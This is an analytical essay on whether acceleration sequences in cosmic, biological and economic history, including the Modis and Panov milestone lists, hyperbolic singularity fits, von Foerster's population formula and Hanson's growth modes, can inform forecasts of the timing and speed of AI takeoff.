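# What Cosmic and Evolutionary Acceleration Can Tell Us About the Speed of AI Takeoff

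## What the acceleration sequences are and what a takeoff forecast asks

An acceleration sequence is a dated list of turning points in the history of the universe, life and human culture, in which the gaps between entries shrink toward the present. Billions of years separate the earliest entries, a few thousand separate the first farms from the first writing, and a few decades separate the most recent entries. Such lists belong to "big history", a field that treats cosmic, biological and human history as one continuous process. The idea behind them goes back at least to the 1950s. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technical progress and a point past which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, popularized the lists in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

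Kurzweil and others infer from the acceleration sequences that, because change has been speeding up for billions of years, a still faster change should follow soon, and AI looks like the most likely source of it. This change is usually called takeoff, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which AI sharply raises the growth rate of the economy. Either could happen without the other, so a forecaster has to state which one they are predicting. An AI system could outperform every human researcher while factories, laws and supply chains kept economic growth near its old pace, and widespread automation could raise growth without any system far beyond human ability.

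### The two lists

This literature relies mostly on two lists. The longer one comes from Theodore Modis, who runs a forecasting consultancy. He first analysed 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics objected that the choice could be biased. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, therefore pooled thirteen sets of dates. One was his own, and the twelve from other sources included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, a timeline from the American Museum of Natural History, and a list that the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied on request.

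Together the sets held 302 dates. Modis sorted them into time bins that widen as they go back, and he chose the widths so that each bin caught one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster became the date of a "canonical" milestone, and there were 28 of these. Kurzweil dropped the Big Bang and began with the Milky Way, which leaves the 27 entries of what later writers call the Modis-Kurzweil list. Five of them give the flavour:

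| Turning point | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next entry |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the Milky Way, first stars | 10 billion | 6 billion years |
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million years |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million years |
| Invention of agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 years |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 years |

The list ends with three entries: modern physics (100 years before 2000), DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy (50 years before), and the internet and the sequencing of the human genome (5 years before). The gap between entries lengthens only once, from 71 to 84 million years around the first flowering plants.

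Each date belongs to a cluster, so it can differ from the actual date of the event that the cluster is named after. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs is listed at 54.6 million years ago, about eleven million years too late. The Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms, is listed at 430 million, though Modis dates it to 530 million in his own set. Errors of this size hardly matter on a scale that runs from decades to billions of years, but the problems with the most recent dates are more serious. Of the twelve outside sets, only Sagan's reached the twentieth century, and its calendar format blurred the dates there. Modis gives the need for twentieth-century data as one of his reasons for adding his own set. The entries nearest to AI, which matter most to a forecast, therefore rest largely on Modis's judgement.

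Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, compiled the other list to estimate how long chemistry took to produce life. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005), he dated 19 "biospheric revolutions", extended their pattern backward, and arrived at five to seven billion years, which is close to or longer than the age of the Earth. From this he argued that the chemistry leading to life may have begun on older planets. A Russian version of the list adds a twentieth entry for 1991, the collapse of the Communist bloc and the spread of global information networks (Korotayev 2025, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*).

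| Turning point | Date given | Gap to the next entry |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 2.5 billion years |
| End of the dinosaurs, rise of mammals | 66 million years ago | 42 million years |
| First stone implements | 2 to 1.5 million years ago | about 1 million years |
| Neolithic revolution (farming) | 12,000 to 9,000 years ago | about 5,000 years |
| Steam and electricity | 1830 | 120 years |

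Every gap in Panov's list is shorter than the one before it, if we take the midpoint wherever he gives a range. He writes that there is no exact method for selecting the revolutions, and that each date could move by up to 30% without harming the analysis. He also warns that this kind of description cannot support serious prediction of the far future.

Modis and Panov compiled their lists without knowing of each other's work, according to Korotayev, a Moscow scholar of long-run social change who asked them both. He also found no shared sources in the bibliographies of Modis's papers and Panov's original Russian article, which drew mostly on Russian scientists. Only the origin of life has the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov seven, and few of them match.

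Two compilers working separately arrived at the same overall shape, which is some evidence that neither simply invented it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both were retelling the story that leads to modern humans, and both relied on specialists who had already divided the past into periods. Several of Panov's revolutions are the starting dates of the Paleozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras and the Neogene and Quaternary periods. A habit of thought shared by geologists and historians would show up in both lists, even if the compilers had read different sources.

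The pattern in a list of events also depends on where the list starts and ends. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, describes cosmic development as slowing down for a few billion years after the Big Bang. A list that started in the first moments of the universe and covered them in detail would therefore begin with lengthening gaps between events, while one that starts with the Milky Way or with life omits that period.

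A dating error of twenty years makes no difference for events as old as the dinosaurs, but it matters a good deal to anyone using these lists to predict a date in this century. Modis counted his years back from 2000. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) reprints his list and Panov's under the label "years before 2020". It converts Panov's dates to fit the label but leaves Modis's figures unchanged, which moves the internet from 1995 to 2015 and the transistor from about 1950 to about 1970.

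In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) revises his earlier milestones and covers only human history. He lists 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023 together with big data and social media. He now puts the domestication of fire at 700,000 years ago instead of 325,000. He grants that picking milestones is inherently subjective and presents the exercise as a heuristic.

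### What the lists measure

A list of dates contains no measurement of progress, so anyone who wants a quantity has to add an assumption. Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone:

importance = complexity added × time to the next milestone

He then assumed that all the milestones are about equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is therefore a constant divided by the gap after it, so a short gap counts as a large jump in complexity by definition. For example, the gap is 45 years after the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and six billion years after the formation of the Milky Way. The cluster therefore counts as adding about 130 million times as much complexity as the Milky Way, although nobody measured the complexity of either.

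The calculation uses only the dates of the events, not what the events were. Korotayev notes that a popular version of the list puts the invention of agriculture at 19,200 years ago, apparently by a misprint, where the academic version has techniques for starting fire. If the two events trade places, the gaps between dates don't change, and neither does any curve drawn through them. Korotayev works with the inverse of the gap, which he calls the macrodevelopment rate. Around 1800, for instance, it was roughly one turning point per century. This rate measures the number of events per year, not the quantity of goods, knowledge or machine ability.

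### Whether, when and how fast

Someone forecasting takeoff may want to know whether a faster period of growth will come, when it will begin, and how fast growth will then be. Evidence about one of these questions doesn't necessarily help answer the others.

Forecasters can roughly agree on when something will happen but disagree completely about what it is. Kurzweil puts the great change around 2045. Korotayev fits a curve to each list and gets a date in the late 2020s, when he expects the pace of global development to stop rising and begin a long decline. Their dates are less than twenty years apart, which is very little on a scale of billions of years. A forecaster could also be fairly sure that growth will speed up again some day but have no idea in which century. Bellina and colleagues, for example, model the acceleration but consider a reliable date almost impossible to estimate.

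The lists contain very little information about the speed of a takeoff, less than about any other question in a takeoff forecast. They record the time between transitions, whereas takeoff speed concerns how long one transition lasts, or how steeply output or ability climbs during it. Farming and steam power appear in the lists as single dates, though each took generations to spread. To get from "the next turning point should come within a few decades" to "the economy will double in a year", a forecaster needs a further premise, for example that shorter gaps go with more abrupt transitions. That premise may be true, but a list of dates isn't enough to establish it.

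The lists also don't show what will cause the next change. Modis already counts AI as a past milestone, and he expects the next one around 2050, probably a mix of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. Even a reader who accepts his whole sequence would need a separate argument that the next acceleration, if there is one, will be an AI takeoff.

### How evidence of this kind counts

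Most of the disagreement comes down to how much a pattern in the past should move a forecast, and an everyday case helps to fix the terms. Someone comes home in the evening, presses the switch in the hall, and no light comes on. Has the power failed in the whole street? Suppose that power cuts strike there on one evening in a hundred. That figure is the prior, the probability given to a claim before counting the evidence in question. In a power cut the lamp is certain to stay dark. With the power on it stays dark only if the bulb has gone, say one time in fifty. The likelihood ratio states how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and here it is 1 divided by 1/50, or 50. The rule for combining the two is short:

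odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 99 become 50 to 99, so the chance of a power cut rises from one in a hundred to about one in three.

The prior came from counting all evenings. If a gale is blowing, the resident might count only stormy evenings, when the power fails one time in ten, and the same dark lamp then makes a power cut about 85% likely. The reference class is the set of past cases treated as similar enough to the present one to forecast from, and the choice of it can matter as much as the evidence. Now suppose the resident looks outside and sees a dark street, but the street has never had lamps. It would look dark with or without a power cut, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation should not change the estimated probability of a power cut.

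A takeoff forecast claims that a faster period of growth lies ahead, and the evidence is a list of milestones with shrinking gaps between them. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more probable the list is if the claim is true than if it is false. Even a real acceleration in the past may not distinguish well between these possibilities. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* observes that Modis's data fit both the run-up to a singularity and the first half of a logistic curve, the S-shaped path of a process that speeds up and then levels off. If both predict the data equally well, the data cannot favour one over the other. The reference class is also open to dispute, since it might include all 27 milestones or only the handful of occasions when human economies began to grow faster.

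Three standard criticisms would push the likelihood ratio further toward 1. First, people choose which events to list, and they know and care more about the recent past, so their lists may become denser toward the present whether or not the pace of events really increased. Second, the lists are usually plotted with time before the present on one axis and time to the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales, and this may turn almost any list that runs up to today into a nearly straight line. Third, only histories that produce observers can be observed, so every observer might find an accelerating past, including observers who will see no further acceleration.

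There are four views of what we can still learn from the sequences after these objections. The boldest forecasters, such as Kurzweil, use them to predict a date. More cautious ones take only a weak prior from them, giving some extra probability to growth speeding up again because it has done so before. Some writers treat the sequence as a motivating story that makes a radical future thinkable but doesn't help estimate its probability. Others think it provides no information about takeoff or, if anything, suggests a slowdown.

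## The case for reading a date off the sequence

The boldest forecasters use the shrinking gaps between turning points to predict a date. If the gaps keep shrinking in a regular way, they must eventually reach zero. A curve fitted to the turning points gives the year when this happens, which is the singularity date. Such a date would appeal to anyone forecasting takeoff because it would not depend on anyone's opinion about AI.

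### Two lists on one curve

The best argument for the date comes from Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*. He doubted both lists at first, and he still objects to many of their milestones and dates. He changed his mind when he fitted a curve to each list and got almost the same equation twice. For each list he searched for the singularity date that brought a simple curve closest to the macrodevelopment rate, the inverse of the gaps. Bellina and colleagues quote the results as follows:

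Modis's list: ρ = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Panov's list: ρ = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

Here ρ (rho) is this rate, in turning points per year, and t is the calendar year, with years BCE as negative numbers. The expression in brackets is the time left until the singularity date, which is 2029 in the first formula and 2027 in the second. Each gap equals the time left divided by the formula's constant, 2.054 in the first and 1.886 in the second. In 1829, for example, 200 years remained until 2029, so the first formula gives a gap of 200 / 2.054, or about 97 years. Two thousand years before the singularity date, the gap was about 970 years. As the time left approaches zero, the gaps shrink to zero and the rate grows without limit.

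This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with size, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In exponential growth, a quantity doubles at fixed intervals and never reaches infinity. Korotayev fitted both curves to Modis's list. The hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rate and the exponential for 28%.

His two fits could have differed in their dates, their constants and how steeply the curves climb. He also fitted the power to which the time left is raised, and got 1.003 for one list and 1.01 for the other, so close to 1 that he dropped it. The fitted dates are two years apart. Remembering the recent past better than the distant past would lead both compilers to produce shrinking gaps, but that alone doesn't explain why their gaps shrink in so nearly the same way.

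The match between the constants is less remarkable than it seems. A constant near 2 means about three turning points for every tenfold stretch of time. Modis lists three between 10,000 and 1,000 years before 2029 (the wheel and writing, Greek democracy, and the invention of zero) and three more between 1,000 and 100 years before 2029. The constant therefore measures how finely the person compiling the list divides the past, and two people summarizing the same history in 20 to 30 entries will divide it about equally finely.

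People who accept the date disagree about what it will bring. Panov, LePoire and colleagues, in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, suggest that today's rapid change may be the continuation of a very long trend. But Korotayev and David LePoire, who edited a book on the subject, both expect the pace to level off, as Modis does with his logistic curve. Yet in 2025 Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev, in *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, gave a probability "close to one" to the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at the human level) by 2027–2029, because these years coincide with the dates of the evolutionary singularity. The coincidence could support such confidence only if the fitted date were reliable to within a few years and had some connection with AI. The equations contain nothing about AI, so the argument depends entirely on the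 reliability of the date.

### New things from old combinations

The curve would be more credible if it had a known cause, and Bellina and colleagues propose one. They start from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the adjacent possible, in which new things arise by combining existing ones, so each new thing adds to what can be combined next.

Suppose that M things exist. Three things allow seven combinations (counting each thing on its own), ten allow 1,023, and twenty allow more than a million. Most combinations lead nowhere, and large ones succeed less often than small ones. Bellina and colleagues therefore give a combination of i things a weight of α to the power i, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The sum over all combinations is then very nearly (1 + α) to the power M, so:

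rate of new things = constant × (1 + α)^M

Each arrival multiplies the rate by the same factor, 1 + α. If arrivals came at a steady pace, the rate would grow exponentially. But a higher rate also means that arrivals come sooner, so the rate feeds on itself twice over and its growth is proportional to its own square:

dρ/dt = βρ², where β is the natural logarithm of 1 + α

When the rate ρ doubles, it climbs four times as fast, so dρ/dt = βρ². The solution is ρ = 1 / (β × time left), the curve Korotayev fitted, with 1/β in place of his constant. Bellina and colleagues estimate α at 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's, and take the closeness of these values as a hint that a similar process underlies both lists.

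The derivation shows how a hyperbola could arise, but it is weak evidence that one did. Bellina and colleagues allow every possible combination because, they say, they know of no specific mechanism behind the turning points. In their equation, M is the number of entries on the list, so the model, taken literally, combines the Milky Way with the first flowering plants. They also use a different version of the model for each set of data. For world population, they count only pairs, since reproduction takes two. For US patents, they replace time with the number of technology codes, the categories that patent offices use. Patents come closer than any milestone list to a direct count of inventions, and the number of patents has grown exponentially since the later nineteenth century, with no singularity. Because combination can produce either exponential or hyperbolic growth in these models, it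 gives little reason to expect the hyperbola to continue.

### Stepping the formula forward

The first formula makes definite predictions. Starting in 2020, we can divide the time left by 2.054 to get the next gap, move forward by that amount and repeat:

| Start | Time left until 2029 | Gap | Next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9 years | 4.4 years | 2024.4 |
| 2024.4 | 4.6 years | 2.2 years | 2026.6 |
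| 2026.6 | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 2027.8 |

The milestones fall near 2024, between 2026 and 2027, and near the start of 2028. By the eleventh step, the gap between milestones is two days. Stepping forward from the last entry on Modis's list, the internet in 1995, gives milestones around 2011–12 and 2020, so the starting point isn't arbitrary.

Whether these predictions have come true depends on what counts as a milestone. A sympathetic judge could match the breakthrough of neural networks in image recognition to 2012, the pandemic to 2020 and the spread of AI chatbots to 2024, a year after Modis's own AI milestone. A stricter judge, who wants something on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, could say that nothing since 1995 qualifies. The current gap would then already exceed 30 years, while the formula gives 17, so the prediction would have failed.

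Testing this would need a rule, set in advance, for what counts as a milestone, who decides, and how many misses would disprove the curve. Panov's list has no such rule. Without one, even a sincere forecaster will find a milestone whenever the formula predicts one, because every recent year contains something important.

### A singularity date that has passed

World population provides a better test, because counting people takes less judgment than choosing milestones. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years and fitted a hyperbola to them. The typical error was about 7%, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. They argued that because people communicate and cooperate, a larger population can overcome more obstacles and grow faster. Korotayev emphasizes that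 their equation has the same form as his and that its date matches the one he gets from Panov's list, though he attributes much of the match in dates to coincidence. Bellina and colleagues think the likeness is misleading, because the hyperbola describes the number of people in the population data but the rate of new events in the milestone data, and they trace the two to different processes.

The date has now passed, as UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reported. The United Nations projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) put the world's population at 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026 and its growth rate for the year at 0.83%. With the rounded constants Korotayev uses, the formula gives 430 billion people for that day and a growth rate of 200% a year.

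Sources disagree about when the fit broke, because some look at the growth rate and others at the number of people. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) puts the peak growth rate, over 2%, in 1963, only three years after the forecast. Korotayev dates the population curve's departure from the hyperbola to the early 1970s. Yet Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population ahead of the formula at the halfway point in 1994. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the shortfall from about 1993 and adds that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula had been more accurate than many demographers' projections.

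Comparing growth rates reconciles these accounts. In 1963 the formula required growth of about 1.6% a year, so actual growth of over 2% put the population ahead of the forecast. The required rate then rose to 2% in 1977 and 4% in 2002 while the actual rate fell, but the population stayed ahead until the 1990s. Anyone checking the forecast against population counts would have seen it confirmed for some thirty years after growth stopped accelerating. A slowdown could go unnoticed even longer in a milestone list, which has no yearly growth rate to reveal it.

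The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, explains the failure as a broken feedback loop. More people produced more technology, which supported more people, until population growth slowed. He suggests that AI could restart the loop by turning money into researchers. If he is right, the old curve described a real feedback process, but its date held only while every part of that process kept working. Nothing in the population figures up to 1958 showed that one part was about to fail.

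Von Foerster's group also calculated that Charlemagne could have used their formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Napoleon to within 30, and they themselves to within about ten. Bellina and colleagues treat these margins of error as the time remaining, so in their version Charlemagne would have put the singularity 300 years ahead of his own time and Napoleon 30 years ahead of his. But they are right that the date depends on where the data end. They refitted the population curve with figures from the year 1000 to 2020 and got a singularity in 2084, with a margin of about seven months. United Nations demographers expect the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline, as Foxen (2024) reports in *Growing or shrinking?*. The narrow margin shows only how tightly the data determine the date if the curve continues.

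### How far the date can move

The milestone dates are no more stable. Panov assumed that each phase of evolution is shorter than the last by a constant factor. He estimated the factor at 2.67 and dated the singularity to 2004. Korotayev (2017) also gives both figures in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*. Bellina and colleagues refitted both lists with their own method.

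| List | Fitted by | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Panov's | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov's | Bellina and colleagues | 2016, give or take 3 years |
| Panov's | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Modis's | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis's | Bellina and colleagues | 2058, give or take 18 years |

The 2058 date carries over the twenty-year shift in Modis's dates, and without the shift it becomes 2038. Even so, three analyses of Panov's list give dates spread over 23 years, and two of those dates have already passed. The close agreement between 2027 and 2029, which is central to Korotayev's case, disappears with a different fitting method.

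The dates move so easily because most entries on each list have little effect on them. Moving the singularity from 2029 to 2045 barely changes the gap expected when farming began, because 16 years is about 0.15% of the time that was left. Only entries from the last few centuries can distinguish between such dates, and Modis's list has three usable gaps in that period. With Korotayev's constant of 2.054, the 125-year gap after 1775 implies a singularity in 2032, the 50-year gap after 1900 implies 2003, and the 45-year gap after 1950 implies 2042. The fitted date of 2029 averages over differences this large. On Panov's list, the final gap runs from 1950 to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. If he had chosen a closing event ten years later, the date implied by that gap would have moved by 19 years.

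Other attempts add to the spread of dates. Korotayev recounts that in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated two dates, 1921 and 2025, and that the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko arrived at 1981. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, extrapolates a hyperbola to about 2040, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber gets the same date from his own list. Hyperbolic fits to world output give 2005 and 2048. With this many attempts, some dates were bound to fall close to one another and to whatever year people currently expect AGI.

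Bellina and colleagues reject the idea of a singularity date, although the curve from their own model goes to infinity in 2058. They point to the wide error margins, the dependence on the last data point, and outside limits, such as finite resources, that the model leaves out. They also argue that the infinity arises only because the equation treats time as continuous. Real turning points come one at a time, and a model that advances in fixed steps, such as a year, gives a finite number at every step. To illustrate this, they move Modis's list forward one milestone at a time and get new milestones in 2045 and 2065 (2025 and 2045 if we count from 2000). Because 2065 is later than 2058, they conclude that the concept of a singularity doesn't apply.

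This last argument fails for the calculation they use to illustrate it. Their gaps are 45, 30 and 20 years, each about two-thirds of the one before. Gaps that shrink by a constant fraction add up to a finite total, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. If the calculation continued forever, the milestones would converge around 2103. Moving from event to event has postponed the singularity by 45 years but hasn't removed it. The objections about error margins and missing limits are stronger, and the population forecast shows why the missing limits matter most.

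### What Kurzweil's 2045 rests on

Kurzweil's charts made the countdown famous, but he doesn't get his date from it. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, the blogger Kevin Drum complained that one of the charts in Kurzweil's book stopped about 30 years before the present. Drum extended the line and found that major inventions should already be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that the chart uses logarithmic scales on both axes and is meant only to show that change accelerated in the past. "It is not valid to extend the line," he wrote, because a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot run into the future. He said a forecaster should plot the trend against ordinary time and extend it only after checking that it won't run into a limit. He added that even a double exponential trend never becomes infinite, though it does reach "fantastic levels eventually".

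By this standard, nobody should extrapolate from the milestone list. Plotted against ordinary time, the list follows a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. Korotayev's 28% fit shows that it doesn't follow an exponential, the curve Kurzweil would allow a forecaster to continue.

Kurzweil bases his 2045 date on growth in computing power. According to Drum, Kurzweil thinks computing power is the only obstacle to genuine AI. A $1,000 computer could match an insect's brain when the book came out, and continued doubling would bring it to the level of a human brain in about 20 years. Intelligent machines would then design their successors much faster than people could, leading to a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" in 2045. Each step can be challenged, since computing power might grow more slowly, intelligence might require more than computing power, and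 successors might be hard to improve. But the argument doesn't use the milestones, so removing them all would leave the date at 2045.

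## The case for a weak prior toward faster growth

A forecaster who gives up on singularity dates can still think the past makes another acceleration more likely. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued this since 1998. While Korotayev fits one ever-steeper curve to the whole record, Hanson divides it into growth modes, long periods in which some quantity doubles at a roughly fixed interval. He then asks how long each mode lasted and how much faster it was than the one before.

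Hanson (1998) set out the argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised until December 2000. He restated it for general readers in "The Next Really Big Enormous Thing", an essay that Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, and in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy credits him with the first study of economic output, rather than population, over such a long period. *A note on historical economic growth* reports no known attempt bigger than Hanson's to find out whether another growth mode could follow the present one.

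### Five eras

Hanson counts an event as a turning point only if it changed the rate of growth, whereas Modis and Panov had no fixed rule for choosing theirs. Fire, writing, cities, the printing press and electricity did not change the rate, so he treats each as part of the growth mode in which it appeared. His rule also explains why important events bunch up toward the present. If every mode lasts for a similar number of doublings, and doublings take less time in each new mode, then each mode must be shorter than the last. The gaps between turning points therefore shrink, but the pattern doesn't require them to reach zero on a particular date.

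| Era | What doubles | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universe | Distance between galaxies | 10 billion years | About 1 | None |
| Genomes (in place of the universe) | Genomes | 500 million years | About 19 | None |
| Animal brains | Largest brain | 34 million years | 16 | 300 over the universe, or about 15 over genomes |
| Hunting | Human population | 224,000 years | 9 | 150 |
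| Farming | Population and output | 900 years | 7 to 7.5 | 250 |
| Industry | World output | 15 years | 10 by 2008 | 60 |

The genome row comes from Hanson's later blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, which replaces the universe with genomes as the first era. He starts their doubling about ten billion years ago, which implies the 19 doublings. Earth is less than half that old, so this start date requires life to have begun somewhere else, as Panov also assumed.

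Hanson calculated how fast brains grew from two estimates by Dale Russell. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and the ratio of brain volume to body mass to the power 2/3 doubled about every 50 million. Adding the two rates, after multiplying the mass rate by 2/3, gives 1/50 + (2/3)/70, or about 1/34, so brain volume doubled about every 34 million years. These figures describe only the extreme case, since the typical animal hardly changed in size.

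The figures for the human eras are based on estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. Until a century or two ago most people lived near subsistence, so De Long could infer output from population. Hanson kept most of this series but replaced the oldest figures with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. Those two estimates and a figure of roughly four million people at the start of farming are nearly all the model's data on growth under hunting.

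### Two models of the same data

Hanson tried two ways of joining the modes into one curve. The first adds up one exponential per mode, each starting too small to notice and eventually outgrowing the rest. Fitting human history this way takes four terms, including one with a 58-year doubling time that dominates from 1730 to 1903. Hanson found that term hard to interpret. It seems to be needed only because the Industrial Revolution was too gradual for a sum of three exponentials to fit.

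His second model therefore lets each transition be sharp or gradual. It uses a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is a plain sum. When a is large, output follows whichever mode is bigger, and the switch between modes is sudden. When a is close to 0, the two modes blend over a long time. Hanson's best fit has a = 2.4 for the transition to farming, which makes sense if hunters and farmers competed for the same land. For the transition to industry it has a = 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories. On this reading, the Industrial Revolution is still under way. Today's 15-year doubling time reflects a mixture of the farming and industrial modes, and the economy is moving toward the industrial mode's own doubling time of 6.3 years.

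The models have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for CES. A single hyperbola fits much worse, with an error of 10% and a singularity in 2004. The sum and CES differ far more in their forecasts. If the next speed-up resembles an earlier one, the new doubling time is 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years under the sum, and 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks under CES. Hanson calls the CES result "remarkably precise", but that precision depends on preferring CES to a model that fits nearly as well. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* lists Hanson's paper among the many that never systematically address how to measure quality of fit.

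Hanson also refitted both models using only the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with the century that followed. World output grew 37-fold. The sum model predicted 35-fold growth, and the CES model only 22-fold, because its estimate of when the industrial mode would take over was around 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, from 6.4 to 6.3 years. Hanson concludes that such models are better at estimating growth rates than dates. The test also gives a reason to doubt his choice of the CES model, which did worse and is the source of the forecast of a doubling every two weeks.

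### How fast the next mode would be

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson puts past speed-ups at between 60-fold and 250-fold and says that an economy now doubling every 15 years would soon double in "a week to a month". The division doesn't come out that way:

| Doubling time of industry | Divided by 60 | Divided by 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 6.3 years | 5 to 6 weeks | 9 days |

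Only the second row comes close to his range, so he appears to have carried over the 6.3-year figure from the CES model. That figure is inconsistent with the 60-fold speed-up, which comes from dividing farming's 900 years by 15. Using 15 years throughout gives a forecast of three weeks to three months. With 6.3 years throughout, industry was about 144 times faster than farming, and the forecast becomes 9 to 16 days, close to the 7 to 16 days of the 2004 essay.

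The slower range has better support. A 6.3-year doubling time means growth of about 12% a year, and Hanson's model put the midpoint of the transition to that rate at 2020. Yet he reports in the same article that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003. More recently, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) argued against forecasts of 10% or more and said that even 4–5% a year in advanced economies would be massive. Even the slower range would far exceed the usual threshold for explosive growth of 30% a year, since an economy that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year.

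Unlike a list of milestones, growth modes also give some indication of how abrupt a takeoff would be. In Hanson's account, each switch took much less time than one doubling under the old mode. The doubling time was about 250,000 years before farming, which spread within a few millennia, and 900 years before industry, which spread within a few centuries. A similar switch today would take less than 15 years.

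Hanson illustrates this with a transition as gradual as the industrial one. World growth is 6% in 2039 and 2040. In 2041 the increase is no bigger than a normal fluctuation, and in 2042 growth reaches a noticeable 8%. It then rises to 14%, 50%, 150% and, in 2046, 500%. Someone who waited for clear evidence in the growth figures would have two or three years to prepare. The new mode might last only about a year, the time needed for ten or so monthly doublings. Hanson doubts that many faster modes could follow before growth ran into physical limits.

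### When it would come

To estimate when the next growth mode will begin, Hanson assumes that modes last for similar numbers of doublings. By 2008 the economy had doubled 10 times under industry, compared with 9 times under hunting and 7 under farming, so a change was already overdue by this measure. Brains doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if industry also lasts for 16 doublings, he puts the change at about 2075. But six more doublings at 15 years each would take until about 2098, so his date also seems to assume that the industrial economy will speed up.

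His paper has a wider set of dates, because he tried different assumptions about what stays similar from one mode to the next:

| What stays similar | Dates based on human modes | Date based on brains |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total output during a mode (CES) | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Growth of the mode's own part of the economy while it dominates (CES) | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |
| Growth in total output during a mode (sum of exponentials) | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |

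In every row the brain era gives the latest date, by 45 to 96 years. Genomes would push it back further, since nineteen doublings at 15 years each would keep the industrial mode going until about 2143. They would also widen the range of forecast speeds, because a 15-fold speed-up would leave the economy doubling about once a year. Adding billions of years of history to a forecast based on two human transitions therefore makes it later and less precise here.

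### How much probability this is worth

Hanson presents this pattern as a reason to take the possibility of a new growth mode seriously. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. He calls the eras before humans very speculative and grants that only fools would confidently expect every pattern to continue. But he thinks it "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see", since past transitions are among the few concrete guides to what another would look like.

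The argument works best against the view that a further speed-up is almost impossible because growth has been steady for a century. Growth under farming was roughly steady for thousands of years, and a merchant in 1700 could have used that record to rule out the Industrial Revolution. If growth stays steady within each mode until the mode ends, a steady century is about equally likely whether or not a change is near, so it can't justify putting the probability of a speed-up close to zero.

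A rough count of past changes gives some idea of how far above zero the probability should be. Human economies have changed growth mode twice in about 27 doublings, or roughly once every 14. At 15 years per doubling, about five doublings remain before 2100. If each carries a 1-in-14 chance of a new mode, the chance of one by then is about 30%, and the chance within the next 15 years is about 7%. Including the brain era gives three changes in about 43 doublings, which is almost the same rate, so on this way of counting, pre-human history barely affects the estimate.

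The estimate depends heavily on whether we measure time in years or in economic growth. Two changes in the last 10,000 years amount to one every 5,000 years, which gives only about a 1.5% chance of another by 2100. Hanson counts growth instead because a new mode may need an economy of a certain size. Farming may have required a dense enough population of hunters, and industry a large enough population of farmers. Alternatively, people in a bigger economy may make more attempts to find a faster way to grow. Both ideas are reasonable, but two or three transitions are hardly enough to confirm them. Both estimates assume that a faster mode is possible at all. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that the evidence fits a one-off modern transition at least as well as continual acceleration, and someone who finds that convincing should lower both estimates.

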